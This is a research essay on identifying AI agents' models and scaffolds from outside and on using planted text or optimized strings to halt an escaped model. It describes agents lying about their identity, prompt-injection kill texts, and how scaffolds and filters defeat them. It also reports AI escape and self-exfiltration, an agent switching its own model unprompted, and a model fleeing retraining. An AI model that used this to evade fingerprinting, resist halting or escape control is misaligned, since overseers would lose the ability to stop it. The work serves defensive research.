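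Other evidence about a model depends much more on the scaffold. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (*Known By Their Actions*, 2026) identified models from the clicks, scrolling and pauses of browsing agents. With six models, their classifier scored about 0.8 out of 1 when the scaffold stayed the same, but only 0.10 to 0.21, close to chance, when they trained it on one scaffold and tested it on another. Training on both scaffolds restored most of the accuracy, so a defender using this method needs examples from the scaffold the model is using to recognize the model.

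### Traces left by the scaffold

The text an agent writes says much less about its scaffold than about its model. Pasquini and colleagues therefore looked for things that the scaffold decides by itself, whatever the model wants. Four of them are especially useful:

- **Masking secrets.** Some scaffolds shorten passwords and keys in a tool result before the model reads it. If the agent later tries to log in with a shortened password, the defender sees the altered version.
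- **Cutting long output.** Scaffolds cut long tool results at different lengths and keep the beginning, the end or both. A defender can place different codes throughout a long page and see which ones the agent uses.
- **Ending slow commands.** When a server doesn't answer, some scaffolds stop the command after a set time. Others let the model continue while the command runs in the background.
- **Running tool calls in parallel.** If a model asks for four checks at once, one scaffold may send all four requests together, while another waits for each answer before sending the next.

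One decoy, a system for updating a group of servers, tests all of these except truncation of long output. Its log contains three credentials, which each scaffold shows to the model differently.

| Credential in the log | Hermes Agent | OpenClaw | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password inside a web address | Whole | Shortened | Whole | Whole |
| Two-part token | Shortened | Whole | Whole | Whole |
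| Three-part token | Shortened | Shortened | Whole | Whole |

Suppose an agent logs in with the complete password from the web address. OpenClaw would have shortened it, so three candidates remain. If the agent then uses the complete three-part token, the defender can also rule out Hermes Agent. Each observation allows a set of scaffolds, and the answer must lie in all the sets:

{Hermes Agent, OpenCode, Claude Code} ∩ {OpenCode, Claude Code} = {OpenCode, Claude Code}

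These two scaffolds don't mask anything, so more credentials would not help tell them apart. The decoy also waits 150 seconds before answering one request and records whether the agent closes the connection or sends other requests in the meantime. It answers several shorter requests after a second or two, which shows whether the scaffold sends them together.

Some of these observations are only suggestive, because the model can cause them as well as the scaffold. For instance, a model might set its own time limit, or ask for one check at a time even though its scaffold could run several. Shibboleth uses such evidence to favor one candidate scaffold, but not to rule out the others.

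### How well it identified four scaffolds

Pasquini and colleagues wrote their rules from the scaffolds' source code before running the test. The rules identified the right scaffold in 92% of runs: 87% for Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, 93% for OpenCode and 96% for Claude Code. In 44% of all runs, the identification rested on firm evidence and was always correct. Another 47% relied on suggestive evidence. Three of the six errors came from sessions of four to six requests, which gave the decoy too little information to tell the scaffolds apart.

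This is good evidence that a defender can distinguish these four scaffolds from outside. However, the researchers designed the decoy to separate these four, and a fifth with similar defaults could be hard to tell from one of them. Claude Code ran only with Claude Opus 5, which ran in no other scaffold, so the model's behavior may have contributed to the Claude Code result.

Websites can use other evidence to identify browsing agents. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) recorded request timing, network connection details, and mouse and keyboard activity on purpose-built pages. Their classifier identified all six agents they tested without error. Three of the six used the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, so their differences came from their scaffolds. Network details alone could not reliably tell Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's agents apart. *FP-Agent* (2026) also found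 that some browsing agents share browser characteristics, which depend on the computer or cloud service where the agent runs.

### Agents told to hide their identity

An attacker can tell an agent to lie about its model. Pasquini and colleagues tested this with six models by adding a system prompt instruction to claim to be a particular other model. The agents gave the false name in 92% of runs. The accuracy of the declared names fell from 95% to 8%, while that of the writing-style method fell only from 81% to 77%. The writing-style method had already been given data from the same models, scaffolds and task, which helps explain why it did much better here than in the main evaluation.

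The combined method also fell to 8%, because it trusted any valid name. The researchers could raise this to 79% by accepting a name only if they had writing samples from that model. But all the false names in the test belonged to models they had no samples from. An attacker who used the name of a model they did have samples from would get around this fix. The researchers also didn't tell the agents to disguise their writing, which would be a harder test.

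Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *AgentTrace*, found writing style much less useful. They told five older open models to pretend to be GPT-4o, and a style classifier identified the real model in only 29.6% of cases, including those where it really was GPT-4o. Shibboleth may do better because its decoys require several pieces of ordinary prose, while these agents worked mainly with structured tool calls. A different method reached 96.0% by telling the agents to copy awkward strings into a tool call and recording how they corrected the resulting errors. Like LIDAR, it requires a known scaffold and control over the agent's instructions.

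Lying about a scaffold's name doesn't change how it masks passwords or handles slow commands, but the attacker can change some of that behaviour directly. Anthropic's *Claude Code settings* lists options for the default time limit on commands and the maximum length of their output before the scaffold cuts it off. A defender who knows only the default values could mistake an altered copy of Claude Code for a different scaffold.

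### Scaffolds that match nothing on the list

Shibboleth bases its scaffold rules on the source code of about 20 scaffolds, so it can sometimes identify one that its authors never tested. For example, only one of these scaffolds closes an unanswered request after 30 seconds. In a small deployment on the internet, Shibboleth also identified DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek Harness, although neither was in the main experiments. Pasquini and colleagues don't report how accurate such identifications are.

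A scaffold written for private use is harder to identify. If its behaviour matches no entry on the list, the defender at least learns that it is unfamiliar. But it may happen to behave like a known scaffold in every test, and the defender would then confidently misidentify it. More tests make this less likely, but nobody seems to have measured how often it happens. The experiment that withheld a scaffold from the style classifier doesn't show this, because it tested only whether the classifier could name the model.

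Results for unfamiliar models suggest that the problem is serious. When Wang and colleagues tested LIDAR on samples from models missing from its reference data, it wrongly attributed 12% to 15% of them to known models. At the same settings, it failed to identify 24% to 29% of the samples from models in that data. The researchers left unknown scaffolds to future work.

A defender can still learn something useful about a scaffold without identifying it. If an agent repeatedly uses codes from the beginning and end of a long page but none from the middle, its scaffold probably cuts out the middle. That helps the defender decide where to put text that the model should read.

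### What a correct match leaves hidden

If the scaffold is public, a defender who identifies it correctly can install the same software and inspect its standard prompt, built-in tools and methods for shortening a long history. The defender still has to find the right version, and the attacker may have changed the code.

Even an unmodified scaffold can give the model very different inputs for different users. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Configuration* describes a file, SOUL.md, that defines the agent's identity and comes first in the system prompt. Separate files store lasting memories and skills that the agent has written for itself. Two copies of Hermes Agent could therefore handle passwords and slow commands identically while giving their models different instructions and information.

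A defender who has correctly identified the scaffold may still not know which role its user has assigned or which private tools the user has added. Either can determine whether an attack string works, as Park and colleagues found for role prompts and Zhou and colleagues found for additional tools.

The attacker's input filters are also hard to detect from outside. If an agent ignores a planted instruction, a filter may have removed the text, or the model may have read it and refused, and the defender sees the same requests either way. The defender could put a harmless code on the same page and check whether the agent uses it, but a filter that removes single sentences might delete the instruction and leave the code.

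The defender also can't see the agent's task or history, although the agent's behaviour gives clues to both. An agent that asks for deployment keys reveals part of its goal, but not the exact request it received or what it read on other systems. The history keeps growing, so by the time the defender has enough evidence to identify the scaffold, the model's input has changed.

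## What does this mean for a defender who holds a copy of an escaped model?

A developer whose model has escaped is better informed than the defenders in the earlier experiments, because the developer still has a copy of its weights. The AI is running on computers the developer can't switch off, so the developer hopes to find an input that makes it stop. But the developer doesn't know the scaffold, since the AI, or whoever took it, may have written a new one.

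In remarks quoted in *Linkpost for Jan Leike on Self-Exfiltration*, AI alignment researcher Jan Leike suggests as a rule of thumb that a developer controls a model if it runs on the developer's own servers. Once it runs elsewhere, the people who manage those servers may not respond or cooperate. Leike thinks an escape is probably impossible to reverse because copies are easy to make and hard to find.

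No model is publicly known to have escaped in this sense. In July 2026, Hugging Face detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems, and days later OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, says that AIs have already broken into other systems and out of containment, but that full escape is still hypothetical.

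The scaffold could also escape without the weights. A commenter in *But have the weights left the server*, a forum discussion of the July incident, points out that an agent's software could run elsewhere and use stolen credentials to call the model on the developer's servers. The developer would hardly need an attack string in that case, because every input would pass through its own machines. Once it noticed, it could read the whole context and cancel the credentials. Responding is harder when the weights themselves have escaped.

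### What the copy reveals

With the copy, the developer can compute gradients and run as many trials as its computers allow, without failed attempts alerting the escaped AI. The developer can also read the copy's written reasoning and discard strings that the copy identifies as an attack. But the copy contains no information about what has happened to the escaped AI since it left.

| Part of the situation | Does the copy reveal it? | What the developer can do |
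|---|---|---|
| Weights at the time of the escape | Yes | Compute gradients and test strings in private |
| Chat template | Only the one used in training | Include altered templates in the tests |
| System prompt, memory and history | No | Invent many plausible versions |
| Tools and the format for actions | No | Test in many public and home-made scaffolds |
| Input filters | No | Test against published defences |
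| Later fine-tuning | No | Test on several fine-tuned versions of the copy |
| A place where the AI will read the text | No | Look for traces of its activity |
| Whether an attempt worked | No | Watch for changes in its behaviour from outside |

The developer first has to know that the AI is its own model. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their key needs was to work out who was behind the attack. Fingerprinting methods such as Shibboleth could help, although an escaped AI might lie about its name or disguise its writing.

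The escaped model's weights may also change. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that anyone who holds a model's weights can alter them and remove its safety constraints. Collins (2026), in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, reports that an agent changed its own underlying model without being told to. If an escaped AI did this, it would no longer match the developer's copy at all.

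An escaped AI might leave its weights unchanged. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes a hypothetical model that flees because it can't be sure a successor would share its goals. If an escaped AI distrusts retraining for the same reason, the developer's copy could continue to match it for a long time. This is only an inference, and it wouldn't apply to a human thief who wanted to retrain the model.

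### The closest experiment

No published experiment seems to have tested the whole case, in which a developer uses the exact weights to write text for a scaffold it can't see and gets no feedback. The closest is KILLBENCH, a benchmark from *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2025). It measures whether text planted on a web page can halt an agent carrying out a harmful task.

Lee and colleagues distinguish two ways for such text to fail. Delivery fails if the text never reaches the model, for example because the scaffold cuts it off or the agent never opens the page. Compliance fails if the model reads the text and carries on. KILLBENCH measures only compliance. It uses one scaffold and always puts the text on the second page the agent visits, so its results are upper limits on what the same text would achieve in practice.

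The benchmark has 550 harmful requests and compares four kinds of text:

- a handwritten injection that orders the agent to stop
- a legal notice that cites laws on computer misuse
- a GCG suffix optimized on Llama-3.1-8B
- AutoGuard, a readable text that an automated search developed using other models, and which tries to convince the agent that its task is illegitimate

The table gives the share of runs in which the agent halted as soon as it encountered the text, excluding runs in which it had already refused. A "forewarned" agent has a system prompt instructing it to ignore any halt signal on a page. The last row is an open model with its safety training removed.

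| Agent | Handwritten order | AutoGuard | Legal notice | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 89.4% | 74.4% | 27.9% | 5.0% |
| Grok-4.3, forewarned | 6.3% | 32.3% | 4.3% | 3.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 96.6% | 82.8% | 73.5% | 11.0% |
| GPT-5.2, forewarned | 20.2% | 18.5% | 17.9% | 7.4% |
| Uncensored Qwen3.5-35B | 36.4% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Changing only the system prompt cut the handwritten order's success on Grok-4.3 from 89.4% to 6.3%. Park and colleagues found no drop this large when they tested personality prompts on much older models, but this system prompt was written specifically to have that effect. An escaped AI has good reason to expect attempts to stop it, so the forewarned rows are probably the better guide for a defender.

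Even those rows may overstate the defender's chances. Lee and colleagues' agents were mostly ordinary models that a user had tricked into a harmful task, and some of the planted texts work by getting the model to reconsider whether the task is allowed. An AI that escaped to pursue its own goals may have no such doubts. But two of the texts still halted the uncensored model in more than a third of runs, so a model can be stopped even without intact safety training.

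GCG's results matter most to a developer who has the weights. Its suffix halted an average of 3.7% of runs across the benchmark, where both the model and the surrounding text differed from those used in the search. Lee and colleagues therefore also tested it on Llama-3.1-8B in the exact context they had optimized it for. There it halted 14.6% of runs with the requests used in the search and 14.0% with new requests of the same kinds, but only 2.4% with other kinds of harmful request.

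Lee and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is structural, because GCG needs the target's weights and an unchanging context, and an outside defender normally has neither. A developer with a copy of the model meets the first requirement. The 14% success rate still suggests that weights alone don't make GCG strong at this task. But they compare that rate with the other texts' results on different models, which doesn't show that a readable text would have done better on Llama. They also optimized the suffix in a single context and acknowledge that optimizing over many scaffolds could raise its success rate.

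### How the developer could prepare

The earlier experiments suggest a procedure. Nobody has tried all of it together, so this is an inference from its parts:

1. **Collect scaffolds.** Include public agent frameworks, altered versions of them, and different templates, tools, memories and filters. The developer can also run the copy in a simulated escape and record what scaffold it builds for itself.
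2. **Set some aside.** Hold out entire scaffolds, not just new combinations of familiar parts.
3. **Search across the rest.** Optimize strings for their average success over many contexts, and have a capable model write readable attacks as well.
4. **Test on the held-out scaffolds.** Record whether the copy stopped, whether it stayed stopped, and whether it noticed the attack.
5. **Choose a varied set.** Prefer strings that fail in different scaffolds.

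A defender can use the copy to predict the escaped model's scaffold, because the escaped model may have written that scaffold itself and started with the same weights. No ordinary attacker has this advantage. The prediction could still be wrong, because the copy might behave differently if it suspects a test, and the real scaffold depends on what machines and software the escaped model could get.

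The last step matters because the strings with the best individual results may all fail in the same places. If p_i(s) is the chance that string s works in scaffold i, the developer wants a set S that maximizes

V(S) = (1/n) Σ_i [1 − Π_{s∈S} (1 − p_i(s))]

The product is the chance that every string in the set fails in scaffold i, assuming attempts within one scaffold are independent. V(S) is therefore the chance that at least one string works, averaged over the n scaffolds. Suppose there are ten scaffolds, and string A always works in scaffolds 1 to 6, B in 1 to 5, and C in 8 to 10. B works in more scaffolds than C, but adding B to A leaves the number of scaffolds covered at six, while adding C raises it to nine.

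The developer may also have an attacker model that was trained against the escaped model. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) describes how GPT-Red, a model trained to write injections, plays against a defending model to make that model more robust. After an escape, such training would help the developer because the attacker would already be adapted to the escaped model, but the escaped model would also have been trained to resist it.

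### Ten attempts against one hidden scaffold

A developer with ten strings might estimate that each has a 20% chance of working. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. But all ten go to the same AI, and its scaffold may contain something that defeats them all.

Suppose half of all possible scaffolds block every attempt, and each attempt has a 40% chance in the other half. The average is still 20%, but the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.6^10), or about 50%. Five attempts already give 46%, and more than ten cannot raise the chance above 50%.

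Failed attempts can also alert the AI, as the standard injections in *Say Shibboleth* did. To include this, let b be the share of scaffolds that block everything, q the chance of success per attempt in the others, and a the chance that a failed attempt makes the AI block all later ones. With n attempts, the chance of at least one success is

P = (1 − b) × q × (1 − k^n) / (1 − k), where k = (1 − q)(1 − a)

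Here k is the chance that an attempt fails without alerting the AI, so that the next attempt can still succeed. The table gives P for ten attempts.

| Assumption about scaffolds | No failed attempt alerts the AI | Half of failed attempts alert it |
|---|---|---|
| Each attempt has a 20% chance in every scaffold | 89% | 33% |
| Half block everything, half allow 40% per attempt | 50% | 29% |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an average success rate over simulated scaffolds is not enough to plan with. When failures raise the alarm, most of the total chance of success comes from the first attempt, so the developer should start with the string most likely to work, or least likely to be noticed, rather than test a weak one first.

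The developer can learn from failures if it can observe them. In the example where half of scaffolds block everything, five failures without an alarm raise the probability of a blocking scaffold from 50% to 93%. It would then make sense to try a different approach instead of a sixth similar string. A developer that can't tell whether the AI read the strings can't draw this conclusion, because all five might have failed to reach the AI.

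The escaped AI may also be running in many copies. If they share a scaffold, a string that stops one may stop most of them. The highest halt rate in KILLBENCH was 98.1%, for AutoGuard against an agent built on Grok-4.3 that could also see images. If 1,000 copies each read a text that effective, about 19 would carry on, and they could make more copies. Halting an AI this way may give the defender time, but it doesn't remove the AI from the machines it occupies.

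### How far can the context drift?

The developer may benefit from limits on how freely the AI can change its context. Models tend to perform worse when the control tokens differ from those used in training, so keeping roughly the original template would help the AI stay capable. The AI also has to read text from outside to get anything done. The developer may therefore be able to guess the markup around the string fairly well, but this is an inference, and I know of no measurement of how much ability a frontier model loses with each kind of change.

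The argument also covers only part of the context. Two scaffolds can use the same template but give the model different instructions and tools, and they may require its actions in different forms. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), which studies hidden triggers in agents, gives the example of one scaffold that accepts a command in a single block of code and another that needs a structured list of keystrokes. The model must write different tokens to issue the same command in each, and text in any other form does nothing.

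This matters less if the developer only wants the AI to stop, because a refusal doesn't need a particular form. But a refusal may not end the run. KILLBENCH's scaffold could retry each model call up to three times. Lee and colleagues counted a halt only if the agent took no further steps towards its task, and some agents refused and then resumed it.

An escaped AI could also use the defences that developers have published to protect agents from prompt injection, such as filters and randomized prompts. Other defences restrict the agent's actions. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) limits what untrusted data can influence, *Sapien* (2026) uses a policy engine, and *AgentVisor* (2026) aims to prevent unauthorized tool calls.

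Defences that restrict actions should be less useful against a request to stop, because they can block an unauthorized payment but can't make a model continue once it refuses. Filters and changed wrappers threaten an optimized string more directly, since they can remove it or alter the tokens around it.

*Sapien* also reports that the best current safeguards against prompt injection remain vulnerable. This is only limited encouragement for the developer, because the strongest attacks adapt to their target. According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, some of these attacks don't require the target's weights, but they do require feedback on whether each attempt succeeded. The developer can get that feedback from its copy in a simulated scaffold, but perhaps not from the escaped model.

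### Arguments about relying on a copy

The strongest argument for preparing such attacks is that very capable systems can have weaknesses that a determined search will find. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organization FAR AI, discusses attacks on KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human. An adversary trained to exploit KataGo won 76% of games even when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move, thousands of times more than it needs to play at a superhuman level.

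The same work shows why an exact copy could matter. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, the attack won only about 3% of games against two other strong Go programs it had not trained against. A human member of the team then adapted the strategy after a few games and often beat one of those programs, which shows that feedback helps too. Attacking a Go program is easier than attacking an escaped AI, however, because both players see the whole board and no scaffold hides it.

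According to the essay, if researchers solve robustness late, the most advanced systems will be hard to exploit, but the weaker systems that come before them will remain vulnerable. A retained copy would then be most useful against an early escape and might fail against the AIs that people fear most. If nobody ever solves robustness, attackers may keep finding new weaknesses, but the essay suggests that a system could still detect exploitation and learn to defend itself while running. Each failed attack on an escaped AI with that ability would leave the developer's copy further out of date.

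Writers on emergency responses have paid the idea little attention. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures that the United States could take quickly and alone: nuclear explosions in space to damage electronics, an internet shutdown, and AI tools built to compete with the rogue AI or delete it. Vermeer finds none of them likely to be reliable. For example, covering the continental United States with a strong enough pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations and do enormous damage to human infrastructure.

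Adversarial inputs are not among the three options, and Vermeer leaves out methods to persuade or coerce an AI. But the paper calls for research into further options and recommends using several in layers. Compared with a nuclear pulse, a planted text is cheap and does little physical damage, so it could be worth trying even if it succeeds far too rarely to rely on, provided a failed attempt doesn't spoil a better plan.

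Planted text can also stop agents that are doing harmless work. GPT-5.2 completed 78.7% of the harmless tasks in KILLBENCH without planted text, 22.0% with AutoGuard on the page, and 0.8% with the handwritten order. Text placed on widely read pages could halt large numbers of lawful agents. If the escaped model is also a commercial product, its legitimate copies would be especially exposed, and anyone who found the text could use it against them.

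That leads to a conflict with ordinary security work, because a developer that fixes every weakness it finds in its model also removes the means of stopping an escaped copy. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) trained an agent to run a hidden routine at startup, then tried to suppress the routine with four system prompts in each of the five formats used in training. The routine still ran all 20 times. The paper points out that a prompt able to switch off such behaviour would be a remote kill switch, and therefore a vulnerability.

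A developer could try to avoid this conflict by training a secret stop signal into the model before any escape. The 20 runs offer some support for this, since they show that trained behaviour can survive system prompts that forbid it. *Lazare, veni foras* describes how someone who can edit a model's weights but can't control its scaffold might add a hidden trigger. But nobody seems to have tested such a stop signal on an AI that was trying to remove it, and the signal would still have to reach the model. If the signal leaked, it could also be used to stop every legitimate copy.
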